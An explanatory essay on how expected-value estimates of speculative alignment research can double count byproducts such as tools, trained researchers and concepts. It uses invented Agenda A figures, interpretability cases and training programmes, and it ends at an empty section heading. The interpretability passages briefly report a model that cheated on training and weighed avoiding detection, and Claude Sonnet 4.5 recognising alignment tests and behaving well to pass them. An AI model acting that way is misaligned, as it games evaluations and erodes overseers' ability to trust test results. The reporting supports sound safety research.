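# Double counting of byproducts in expected-value estimates of speculative alignment research

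## What does an expected-value estimate of a research agenda add up?

An expected-value estimate is a single number for the value of a project whose outcome is uncertain. The estimator lists the possible outcomes, estimates the probability and value of each, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. Funders use these estimates, which range from quick calculations to spreadsheets, to choose between projects with very different risks.

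AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Many of its risky projects are *agendas*, research programmes that each aim at one ambitious goal. An agenda can miss its goal and still produce something useful, such as software, trained researchers or a new idea. A fair estimate of an agenda's value has to include these *byproducts*, but it is easy to include one twice without noticing. This error, which economists call double counting, makes an agenda look better than it is.

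### Outcomes, chances and the baseline

The UK Treasury explains how to calculate an expected value in *The Green Book 2026*, its manual for appraising public spending. An official lists the values a benefit might take, assigns each a probability, multiplies each value by its probability and adds the products. *Hits-Based Giving*, by the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares two grants of $1 million. The first is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, both grants have the same expected value, and the funder would consider them equally promising.

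For a research agenda, the simplest model has two branches. The *success branch* describes the world if the agenda reaches its goal, and the *failure branch* describes the world if it does not. Write p for the chance of success, S for the value in the success branch and F for the value in the failure branch. Then:

expected value = p × S + (1 − p) × F

Research can succeed partially, so a more careful model might have more than two branches, but two are enough to show how the errors arise.

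S and F are both differences, so the modeller has to say what they are measured from. This is usually the *baseline*, the world as it would be without the agenda. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) has analysts describe two future worlds, one with a proposed regulation and one without it, and measure every effect as the difference between them. The forecast without the regulation includes changes in population, technology and prices that would happen anyway, so it can look quite different from the present.

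Suppose an agenda trains ten people who would otherwise have trained at a neighbouring laboratory and done much the same work. The world gains ten researchers compared with today, but almost nothing compared with the baseline, a world without the agenda. Florio, Forte and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Cost-Benefit Analysis of Research, Development and Innovation Infrastructures*, apply the same rule to large scientific facilities, estimating all costs and benefits against a world "without the project".

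### What an agenda leaves behind

One real example is interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind current AI. Its most ambitious form has one goal, which *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes as fully understanding how neural networks work.

Two prominent teams have moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can try to solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Meanwhile, the research has produced usable techniques. Anthropic reports some that describe a model's inner workings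 in plain language, which makes unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

The original goal may still be achievable, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for continuing to pursue it. But estimating the agenda's value today would require a figure for the tools and the people as well as one for the goal. It would also require a baseline estimate of how many of the tools Anthropic would have built anyway under another plan.

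Byproducts matter especially to funders who back projects that will probably fail. Coefficient Giving, when it was called Open Philanthropy, said it was open to funding work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. When failure is that likely, even a modest value assigned to it adds a lot to the estimate. Coefficient Giving now aims for projects where even partial success could be highly valuable. Among the grants it lists as not yet successful are those for gene-drive technology against malaria, which have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives. An estimate that assigned zero value to that outcome would omit the scientific progress.

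### Agenda A

Agenda A is a hypothetical alignment agenda, and all its figures are invented. The units are arbitrary and could stand for money or reductions in risk, as long as every entry uses the same scale.

Agenda A has a 10% chance of reaching its goal, which would be worth 1,000 units over the baseline. If it fails, it still leaves a tool worth 40 units, trained people worth 30 and a concept worth 20, for a total of 90.

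| Branch (invented figures) | Chance | Value over the baseline | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 1,000, with everything included | 100 |
| Failure | 90% | 90 (tool 40, trained people 30, concept 20) | 81 |
| Expected value | | | 181 |

In one line, the correct value is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 90 = 181.

In that table, "with everything included" means that the 1,000 is the whole gap between the baseline and a world in which Agenda A has succeeded. That world also contains the tool, the trained people and the concept, so the 1,000 already includes whatever good they do there.

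The tool's value therefore belongs in both rows of the table, once as part of the 1,000 and once as the 40. This is not double counting, because only one of the two branches can happen, and the tool's value is weighted by 10% in the first and 90% in the second.

The failure branch supplies 81 of the 181 units, or about 45%. That share depends heavily on the chance of success. With the same invented values, it would be about 8% (45 of 545 units) if the chance of success were 50%, and about 90% (89.1 of 99.1 units) if the chance were 1%. The two branches contribute equally when the chance of success is about 8.3%. A mistake about byproducts can therefore distort the estimate more when success is less likely, because byproducts make up more of the total.

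### Do published estimates list byproducts?

Published estimates of alignment work rarely list the value of byproducts, such as a tool, a trained person or a concept, separately from the value of success.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built one of the more detailed public models in 2023, the *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*. It compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk, including risk from AI. The software draws 150,000 samples from the user's assumptions, and in each simulated run chance decides whether certain critical events go well. If they do, the project gets its full calculated value for that run. If they do not, the run records no value, or a negative value, since an effort to reduce risk can also backfire. (Agenda A has no such harmful outcome, which keeps the sums short. A real agenda might well need one.)

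A model with that structure would give Agenda A a value of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, because it would include nothing in the failure branch. Rethink Priorities built a separate module for research projects, but it covers only research on global health and animal welfare. In that module, a project's value comes from moving money to a better intervention, so there is no obvious place to count a trained researcher who goes on to do something else.

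*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simpler estimate. According to a reader's comment, the calculation starts from a 10% chance that the alignment research community averts disaster in the scenarios where its work could matter, then divides that chance by the expected number of people in the field. Averting disaster is the only payoff in the calculation as the commenter describes it. The commenter objects that the result is an average per researcher, when one more researcher probably makes a smaller difference.

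Other exercises rank areas of work without estimating outcomes. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which covers a neighbouring field, more than 20 experts picked the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities. Cost-effectiveness meant an area's importance relative to the effort it needs and how far others already address it. The experts may have considered tools and training when they voted, but each score covers a whole area, so neither can be given a separate value from the ranking.

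On this evidence, published estimates more often omit byproducts than double count them. An estimate of 100 for Agenda A is 81 units too low because it leaves them out, and a funder would be right to want them included. Double counting becomes a risk when someone corrects this omission by adding lines for the tool, the people and the concept to a single-payoff model without checking which of them the figure for success already covers.

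### Double counting and inflated guesses

Double counting means adding the same benefit to a total twice. Prospect magazine gives a standard example from transport. The promoters of a new railway may claim one benefit for faster and less crowded journeys to a place, and another for the rise in the value of land there. But the land is worth more because the journeys are better, so the promoters can claim either benefit but not both.

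EPA (2024) gives two reasons for double counting in its chapter on benefits. One is that categories overlap. An analyst who adds the value of avoided emergency room visits to the value of avoided heart attacks has counted some patients twice. The other is that different valuation methods capture different parts of the total. If one study estimates a lake's value from what visitors spend travelling to it, and another asks people what the lake is worth to them, the survey answers may well include the pleasure of visiting, which the travel study has already measured.

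Both stem from a practical difficulty. Analysts can seldom value all the effects of a policy together, so they value them one at a time and add the results. EPA (2017), an earlier edition of the guidelines, describes a constant balancing act between inclusion and redundancy, with the ideal that analysts measure each effect "once and only once". Ecosystem researchers face the same problem when they value overlapping services. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, has a glossary entry for it, *double counting of services*.

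Overestimating a benefit is a different error from double counting it. Suppose the evaluator of Agenda A values the tool at 80 units in the failure branch, when the correct value is 40. The sum becomes 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 130 = 217, which is 36 too high, even though each benefit is counted only once.

Funders know that inflated guesses are common. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to sometimes favour lower-risk work. The UK Treasury, in *The Green Book 2026*, requires officials to correct for "optimism bias" at the start of an appraisal by raising the estimated costs and timescales and lowering the estimated benefits by a percentage. Ideally, that percentage comes from comparing their organisation's past forecasts with what happened.

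A correction of that sort does little to fix double counting. When a benefit is counted twice, each figure in the sum can be accurate, and better evidence about the tool would only confirm that it is worth 40. A percentage cut might bring the total to the right level by luck, but the size of the error depends on which entries overlap and by how much, which can't be inferred from past forecasting errors. Someone has to check what each entry covers, because a total of 217 could come from an overlap just as easily as from an optimistic guess.

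Few alignment estimates itemise byproducts, so there is no body of published mistakes to learn from. The case for worrying about double counting in this field rests largely on reasoning from the definitions and on practice borrowed from environmental regulation, public spending and the evaluation of scientific facilities. Of these, the evaluation of scientific facilities is the most similar to estimating the value of alignment research. Florio and colleagues sort a facility's benefits by who receives them, such as firms, students, scientists and visitors, and warn against both omissions and double counting. Cost-benefit methods have a long record with roads and clean air, but Florio and colleagues describe their application to research as still in its infancy, with two completed cases when they wrote.

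Byproducts like those of Agenda A can be double counted in three main ways. A modeller counts a tool twice by adding its value to a figure for success that already includes it. A funder counts trained researchers twice if two budgets, say the agenda's and a separate training programme's, are each credited with the researchers' full value and the funder adds the two figures. A modeller counts a concept twice by valuing it as an output of the agenda and again as part of a later success that it helps to bring about.

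## When is a tool's value already inside the value of success?

Suppose the evaluator of Agenda A, the invented example, has valued success at 1,000 units and multiplied that by the 10% chance of success to get 100. The evaluator then notices that the tool, the trained people and the concept will exist whether or not the agenda reaches its goal. They look like a certain gain, so the evaluator adds their full 90 units and gets 190, when the correct total is 181.

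The evaluator is right that the byproducts will exist either way. But the 1,000 already covers whatever they are worth if the agenda succeeds.

### Where the extra nine units come from

Write V for the full value of success and B for the value of the byproducts, which are all that Agenda A's failure branch contains. The evaluator has calculated:

pV + B

Something certain to arrive arrives in both branches, so this is the same as:

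p(V + B) + (1 − p)B

With Agenda A's figures, that is 0.1 × 1,090 + 0.9 × 90 = 190. Success is now worth 1,090 units, although the evaluator began by putting it at 1,000 with everything included. The correct formula leaves V alone and adds the byproducts only in the failure branch:

pV + (1 − p)B

The difference between the two formulas is pB, which for Agenda A is 0.1 × 90 = 9.

The part of V that comes from the byproducts is their *embedded value*. (Double counting can also arise separately from a byproduct's *imputed value*, the share of a later success credited to it for helping to bring that success about.) Another way to avoid the error is to subtract the embedded value from V first. If the byproducts supply 90 of the 1,000 units, the rest of success is worth 910, and the expected value is 0.1 × 910 + 90 = 181.

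This shortcut works only if the byproducts are worth the same whether or not the research succeeds. Suppose they would be worth 150 after a success, because people trained on a working method can do more with it. The rest of the value of success is then 850, and the shortcut gives 0.1 × 850 + 90 = 175, which is 6 too low. The formula pV + (1 − p)B still gives 181, and using it doesn't require working out how much of the 1,000 is due to the tool, which hardly anyone could do.

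### How large the error gets

With all the other invented figures unchanged, the error depends on the chance of success as follows.

| Chance of success (invented figures) | Correct total | Mistaken total | Excess | Excess as a share of the correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 181 | 190 | 9 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 545 | 590 | 45 | 8.3% |

The last column is pB divided by pV + (1 − p)B. It rises with p because the overlap exists only in the success branch, and a higher p gives that branch more weight. The ratio reaches its maximum of B/V when success is certain, which is 9% for Agenda A.

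A tighter limit often applies to long shots. As long as success is worth more than the byproducts alone, the correct total is larger than B, so the relative error is smaller than p. If a funder gives a project a 10% chance of success, this mistake overstates its value by less than 10%.

This holds even though byproducts make up more of the total when success is unlikely, because the overlap with V affects the success branch, which has only 10% of the weight. An inflated guess about what the tool is worth after a failure affects the failure branch, which has the other 90%.

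Other uncertainties can easily exceed nine units. If the evaluator raised the chance of success from 10% to 11%, the correct total would rise from 181 to 190.1, and few people would claim to know a research agenda's chances to the nearest percentage point. For a long shot, leaving the byproducts out is a far bigger mistake than adding them in full. Leaving them out understates Agenda A's total by (1 − p)B, or 81 units, while adding them in full overstates it by 9. The two errors would be equal, at 45 units each, if the chance of success were 50%.

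The error is still worth fixing. It always inflates the total, so it doesn't average out over a portfolio of agendas. It can also be large when the byproducts are worth nearly as much as the goal. Suppose another invented agenda has a 50% chance of success, where success is worth 1,000 units and the byproducts are worth 800. The correct total is 900 and the mistaken one is 1,300, which is 44% too high.

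### When the figure for success covers too little

The correct formula assumes that V covers everything success would bring, but V may leave some of it out. Someone estimating the value of solving alignment will probably think of the disasters it would avert. They are less likely to think of an engineer at an unrelated company who uses the agenda's tool to find faults in a customer service chatbot. That engineer's gain is part of the tool's *stand-alone value*, its worth in uses outside the agenda. Free software from the particle physics laboratory CERN also has stand-alone value, since people outside physics can use it whatever the experiments find.

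Consider a variation on Agenda A in which the 1,000 units cover only the goal. Suppose the tool's 40 units in the failure branch consist of 25 from finding faults in ordinary products and 15 from safety audits. If the agenda succeeds, the 1,000 already includes the benefit of safer models, so the audits add nothing. The fault-finding continues, though, and the 1,000 doesn't include it. To keep the sum simple, assume that the trained people and the concept do nothing after a success that the 1,000 leaves out. The total is then:

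0.1 × (1,000 + 25) + 0.9 × 90 = 183.5

An estimate of 181 would be 2.5 units too low. Adding all 90 units of byproducts to the success branch would give 190 again, which is 6.5 units too high, because that branch was missing only 25 of them.

The formula pV + B, which gives 190, would be correct if the 1,000 left out all the byproducts and they were still worth their full 90 units after a success. The arithmetic alone can't show whether the total contains a double count, so the modeller has to ask whoever supplied the 1,000 what it included.

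A tool's outside uses can disappear if the research succeeds, and interpretability may be an example. Many researchers in that field have believed that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the small computing units of a network. On that view, understanding a network requires first training a second model, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to approximate it in untangled form. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the best-known evidence for this view was misread and that researchers can study the neurons directly. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, full understanding is closer than many people thought, and tools built for untangling networks have lost much of their purpose.

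When a better method replaces a tool, the tool's users still benefit. The engineer with the chatbot switches to the new method and finds at least as many faults as before. Because the agenda also produced the new method, the 25 units stay in Agenda A's success branch, but they now come from the new method, and the old tool adds nothing there. A modeller who entered 25 units for the tool and another 25 for the method would count the same repaired chatbots twice.

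Success can remove the need for a tool. A monitor that searches a model for hidden bad intentions would have little to find if developers could reliably build models without them. If detecting such intentions were the monitor's only use, it would add nothing to the value of the success branch. It could still be worth a lot in the failure branch, where the problem remains.

### One tool, several users

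A tool can appear several times in a list of benefits without being double counted. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool with several uses. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't read. The researchers train one copy of the model to turn an activation into a written description, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. They score each description by how closely the reconstruction matches the original, and train both copies to improve the score.

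In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report using the tool on versions of Anthropic's model, Claude. One model had cheated on a training task, and the tool's descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that it wrongly assumed the user's first language was not English. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

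One tool can have many effects, and an estimate should count each of them, but only once. Catching a cheating model and fixing a language fault are separate benefits. If another laboratory uses the published code to audit its own models, that is a third benefit.

One test of whether two benefits are separate is whether one would remain if the other disappeared. The audit of the other laboratory's models would be just as useful if Anthropic stopped using the tool, so its benefit is separate from the tool's benefit to Anthropic. But if the researchers who traced the language fault and the engineers who corrected the data each claimed credit for a model that answers in the right language, the same benefit would be counted twice, because users got one repaired model and the repair needed both groups' work.

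Two audits can also partly overlap. If two teams examine the same model and would each find the same flaw, the second discovery adds little beyond confirmation, so the two audits together are worth less than the sum of their separate values.

Counting the full value of both a tool and its improved replacement is also double counting. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic technique, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a better version, the J++ lens, which researchers can use in place of the original without changing anything else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team gains 40 units from the original lens and would gain 50 from the new one on the same work. The two lenses together are worth 50 units to that team, so an estimate that added their full values to get 90 would count 40 units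 twice.

Shared code can also save its users money. The code is worth the cost it saves if a laboratory would otherwise have built its own version, or whatever the laboratory achieves with it if the laboratory would have gone without. A modeller has to choose between these values, because adding the saved cost to the full value of the results would count part of the benefit twice.

### Harmful byproducts

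Some byproducts do harm, and the same rules apply to them, except that their value is negative. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists better training of AI models as a possible application of interpretability. People who worry that AI is advancing too quickly may regard that as a harm, because companies could use the same research to build more powerful models sooner.

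Suppose Agenda A's tool also did 20 units of harm in this way (another invented figure). The failure branch would fall from 90 units to 70. If the 1,000 for success already included the harm, the total would be 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 70 = 163. An evaluator who subtracted the full 20 from 181 would get 161, which is 2 units too low because it counts the harm twice in the success branch. But if the 1,000 included only the benefits of success, 161 would be correct.

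Leaving harms out is probably the more common mistake, since the people who propose an agenda have little reason to list them. Evaluators should check which harms, as well as which benefits, the estimated value of success already includes.

### What should an estimate of interpretability have included?

The original hopes for interpretability were mostly about safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues compared interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They thought this might offer a more systematic way to explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps even anticipate the problems of future models.

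In December 2026, Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text had been more successful, and Anthropic was basing monitors for production models on them. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An evaluator in January 2025 could not have known this but could have anticipated some of it. That month, Sharkey and colleagues listed monitoring among the field's possible applications, along with predicting how AI systems will behave. A careful estimate made then might have looked like this.

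| Possible effect | If researchers reach full understanding | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining and anticipating safety problems through full understanding | The main part of V | Nothing |
| Audits and monitoring with partial tools | Nothing extra, because V covers finding safety problems | Whatever they find that other methods would miss |
| Faults found in ordinary products | An extra entry if V covers only safety | Their value over the baseline |
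| Tools for untangling networks | Possibly nothing, if researchers no longer need them | The value of whatever uses they turn out to have |
| Faster development of more powerful AI | A cost, unless V already allows for it | A cost |

Double counting is most likely with audits and monitoring. Finding safety problems was one of the main reasons for wanting full understanding, so any sensible estimate of the value of success already includes it. An evaluator who then added the value of the monitors as a certain bonus would count it twice in the case where the research succeeds.

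The failure branch is harder to quantify. Anthropic tested its text tool on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. An automated auditor with the tool identified that motivation 12% to 15% of the time, without access to the training data that had caused it. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is encouraging, although Anthropic describes the test as a toy version of the problem.

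For the value of the whole agenda, though, "less than 3%" is the wrong comparison. Interpretability research also produced the other tools, so the baseline is a world without any of them. The test measures only what the text tool adds to the others. To estimate the toolkit's total value, an evaluator would need to know how often the auditor succeeds with ordinary methods alone.

A 2025 case comes closer to the right comparison. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When interpretability researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The existing tests had been falsely reassuring, and interpretability work revealed the problem. The value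 of that discovery depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done with the test result, and on whether someone would soon have found the problem another way.

The baseline also depends on what counts as part of the agenda. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method at about the same time. If the agenda is Anthropic's own programme, something like the text tool would probably have existed without it, so the programme's contribution was to produce it sooner or make it better. If the agenda is interpretability research as a whole, it includes Chalnev's work, and more of the tool's value can be credited to the agenda.

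Nobody could have listed the successful tools in advance, and some promising ones disappointed. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had predicted that classifiers built on them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. Someone making an estimate in early 2024 might well have assigned a large value to sparse autoencoders and none to translating activations into text.

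One commenter on their post goes further, arguing that the uses of the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to foresee. The commenter cites Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted what mechanics and evolutionary theory would lead to. This is a fair objection to itemising future tools, but it doesn't justify assigning them zero value. An evaluator can estimate the chance that the agenda will produce some useful tool, and its rough value. For example, the 40 units for Agenda A's tool could stand for a 50% chance of a tool worth 80. Evaluators could at least have foreseen monitoring as a use, even if they couldn't have foreseen the method that made it practical.

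It may also be too early to put interpretability in the failure branch. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. A second model, given short written descriptions of the neurons, could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage or stay inactive on random text. This is far from a complete account of the network, and testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to their own models. Still, the result is a reason to give full understanding more than a negligible chance.

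Anyone deciding now whether to fund more of the ambitious work needs to update the baseline as well as the probability of success. The text tool exists, its code is public, and Anthropic will presumably keep its monitors running whatever the funder decides. An estimate made in January 2025 could rightly include those benefits. By December 2026 they were part of the baseline, so only new tools or improvements to existing ones could count in favour of the next grant.

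## How do trained researchers get credited to two budgets?

Researchers are both an input to an agenda and one of its byproducts, because they do its work and get better at research while doing it. An evaluator can therefore count the same work twice in a single estimate. A funder makes a separate error by adding the agenda's estimate to that of a programme that trains the agenda's staff, which credits the same researchers to two budgets.

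### Work during the agenda and work after it

Agenda A's estimate includes 30 units for trained people if the agenda fails. Suppose there are ten of them (an invented detail, like all of Agenda A's figures). Their work during the agenda affects whether it succeeds, so the 10% chance of success already reflects that work. If the agenda fails, their work has still produced the tool and the concept, which the estimate lists separately. So the 30 units must come from what the ten people do afterwards.

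The estimate must also count only the value the agenda adds to its trainees' later research. Say each of ten people later does research worth 5 units, but would have done research worth 2 units in the same years without the agenda. The agenda then contributes 3 units per person, or 30 in total. The cost-benefit analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider likewise counts only the extra salary trainees go on to earn as the benefit of their training. An evaluator who entered the full 50 units would get 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 110 = 199. That is 18 too high, because the ten people would have produced 20 of those units anyway, and the formula weights them by 0.9.

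Good training may also make the agenda more likely to succeed. If Agenda A would have only an 8% chance with less well-trained staff, and nothing else changed, its total would be 0.08 × 1,000 + 0.92 × 90 = 162.8. The training would then add 18.2 units just by raising the chance of success to 10%. Someone evaluating the training could fairly report this benefit, but Agenda A's estimate of 181 already includes it, so adding 18.2 to that estimate would count it twice.

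### Research staff in the growth statistics

Economists have measured the effect of counting research staff twice, though in their case the duplicate is a cost. To estimate how much research and development contributes to economic growth, they often subtract the parts of output growth due to ordinary labour and capital, and attribute the remainder to research. But company payrolls include research staff. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009) explain in *Measuring the Returns to R&D* that unless the analyst removes these people from ordinary labour, they are counted once as workers and again as research spending.

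The subtraction then removes some of the growth that the researchers produced, leaving only the return on research above what the same labour and capital would ordinarily earn. Schankerman (1981), in *The effects of double-counting and expensing on the measured returns to R&D*, calculated that this made the remainder as much as 30% too low in postwar US manufacturing.

Counting an input twice therefore makes research look less productive than it is. This is the opposite of Agenda A's bias, where counting a benefit twice makes research look more valuable. Later studies of individual companies mostly found a bias in the same direction as Schankerman did. Hall and colleagues describe several that found a downward bias in the measured effect of research when the inputs were uncorrected. In one study of French firms, the bias appeared mainly in comparisons between companies and much less in comparisons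 of the same company over time.

These economists could correct the error because their data separated research staff from everyone else. A funder of alignment research needs a similar record of which people are counted in each figure.

### The same 30 units on two spreadsheets

Suppose a funder pays for Agenda A and for a programme that trains the agenda's junior researchers before they join. Each budget has its own spreadsheet. The agenda's spreadsheet totals 181 units and values the trained researchers at 30 in the failure branch. The programme's spreadsheet values the same people at 30 for the same later research. The funder adds the two and gets 211, which counts that research twice.

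The correct total is still 181, because the agenda's spreadsheet already counts the same people in both branches. Of the 30 extra units, 27 (0.9 × 30) repeat the entry in the failure branch. The other 3 (0.1 × 30) repeat what these people contribute to the 1,000 units for success.

The duplicated 30 units stay the same whatever the chance of success, whereas the 9-unit overlap with the figure for success shrinks as success becomes less likely. The duplication therefore matters most for agendas that are unlikely to succeed. It inflates Agenda A's total by about 17%, and would inflate it by about 30% if the chance of success were 1%.

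Both spreadsheets can be correct on their own. If the people needed both the teaching and the jobs to become good researchers, closing either budget would lose the 30 units. How to divide the credit is disputed. One proposal is the Shapley value, which averages each contributor's marginal value over every order in which the contributors could join. The funder doesn't have to settle that dispute to know that the total gain is 30 units, not 60.

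The correct total could also be 211. Suppose the programme trained twenty people, ten of whom joined Agenda A while the other ten did equally valuable work elsewhere. The programme's spreadsheet would show 60 units, half of which would overlap with the agenda's, so the correct sum would be 181 + 30 = 211. The funder can tell the two cases apart only by finding out who the people are.

### When one budget claims the people and another pays for them

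Counting the trained researchers only once doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of benefit with cost. Suppose Agenda A costs 100 units and the training programme costs 20. The ratio of benefit to cost depends on which budget is credited with the researchers.

| Where the 30 units appear (invented figures) | Agenda A | Training programme | Both budgets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A only | 181 ÷ 100 = 1.81 | 0 ÷ 20 = 0 | 181 ÷ 120 = 1.51 |
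| Training programme only | 151 ÷ 100 = 1.51 | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.50 | 181 ÷ 120 = 1.51 |
| Both | 181 ÷ 100 = 1.81 | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.50 | 211 ÷ 120 = 1.76 |

The first row has no double counting but is still misleading. Agenda A appears to return 1.81 units per unit spent because someone else's budget paid for the training. A rival agenda that trained its own staff and returned 1.6 would look worse, even though it would be a better use of money. The training programme, meanwhile, looks worthless, and a funder who cut it for that reason would lose the researchers it produces.

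Real training programmes face a version of this problem, because other employers usually pay their graduates' salaries. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, discuss it in their 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp, a short programme in which newcomers do a research project in teams. They estimate that producing one new researcher costs roughly $12,000 to $30,000. They point out that the person's later research is "free" to the camp's funder only if government or industry pays for it. If the same funder also supports that research, it would pay about $80,000 a year, and the new researcher would compete with existing projects for the money.

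### Research years

The costs and benefits of training are easier to compare in a shared unit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which uses models built for the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures benefits in *quality-adjusted research years*. One such year is a full year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

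The model adjusts all other work to that standard. A professor's year counts as ten years and a PhD student's as a tenth of a year, and research loses 20% of its value for each year it lies in the future. A programme's benefit is the number of research years with the programme minus the number without it.

The post begins with a simple hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. Without the programme, their careers would be the same except that their research would have no relevance to AI safety. Each student therefore contributes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, and the ten contribute 11.6. (This simple version ignores the yearly 20% discount.)

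With fuller assumptions, a student group at a leading university costs $350,000 and yields about 50 research years, or 140 per million dollars. The post compares this with paying one scientist directly for a year, which costs $500,000 and yields 84 research years, or 170 per million dollars. That single calendar year counts for so much because the post assumes the scientist has ten times average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

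These outputs could easily overlap with those credited to a research budget. If a former member of the student group later won a research grant, the same year of work could be counted in both the group's 50 research years and the grant's total. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* avoids this double count because it compares programmes without adding them up, and it warns that its models may ignore interactions between programmes. A funder who added its figures to those for later grants could count the same work twice.

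The two costs also cover different things. The $350,000 covers running the student group, and its members' future employers will pay for most of the research. The $500,000 covers the research itself. The comparison therefore suits a funder who will never pay the students' salaries, but a funder who also supports their future employers would have to add those salaries to the group's cost.

A research year measures how much work is done, but not what the work achieves. The Center for AI Safety considered estimating each programme's effect on the risk of catastrophe, which would have made comparisons with other causes easier. But that would have required strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes, whereas evidence on how many people enter the field and what they work on is easier to find.

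The choice is sensible, but anyone who combines the two kinds of estimate risks double counting. Agenda A's 1,000 units measure a result that its staff's research years help produce. If a funder converted all those years into units at some exchange rate and added them to 181, the total would count both the work and its result. Only the extra research that people do after the agenda could count towards the 30 units.

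### New researchers and new organisations

Holton and Yagudin looked up the careers of 101 participants from three of the camps and found 21 who had published on AI afterwards but not before. They left out papers from the camp projects and from follow-on work, so the count reflects what people did later. They then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

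Arb also received survey replies from 24 former participants, 4 of whom called the camp pivotal. From all its evidence, Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp, but the assessment includes several less flattering figures. For instance, the rate would be only 1.6% if nobody who ignored the survey had changed career because of the camp.

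One of the 8 people went on to Redwood Research and another to EleutherAI, both of which do research. A funder who supported the camp and either organisation could therefore count the same person in both estimates. The assessment doesn't double count in this way, because it puts no value on a researcher's later work.

Organisations can appear on several lists too. Holton and Yagudin quote the camp's organisers, who list two founders and four employees of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research among their alumni's achievements. In a 2024 survey by MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, one former fellow wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS".

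Both programmes may well be right, since Apollo could have needed people from each. Neither assigns Apollo a value or includes one in a total. But a funder that supported the camp, the fellowship and Apollo's own research would count Apollo's value three times if it listed the full value under each.

That survey received 72 replies, from 46% of the alumni of the first four MATS programmes. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment and 68% had published alignment research during or since the fellowship. Some of the benefit they attributed to the fellowship was doing work sooner. A founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought that something like its agenda would probably have existed anyway, but more than a year later. If so, MATS should get credit for bringing the work forward by more than a year, which may be worth much less than everything Timaeus achieves.

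By 2026, MATS had worked with 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood and other research organizations. When a mentor and a fellow write a paper together, the mentor's employer could reasonably list it as an output of its own research budget.

Later grants add more budgets to which a researcher can be credited. In a 2025 MATS survey, 9 of the 10 respondents from one older cohort had received funding since the fellowship, as had about a fifth of the 18 from a recent cohort. Each new grant is based on its own reasons for expecting good work from the same person.

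Thirty-two respondents also said the fellowship had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, and 21 said it had given them a reference from their mentor. Better skills are the kind of gain that Agenda A's 30 units represent. A stronger résumé is harder to value, because it may only help one person get a job that someone equally good would otherwise have taken. MATS cautions that these answers are the alumni's own views and not a controlled estimate.

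### Sharing out credit for a career

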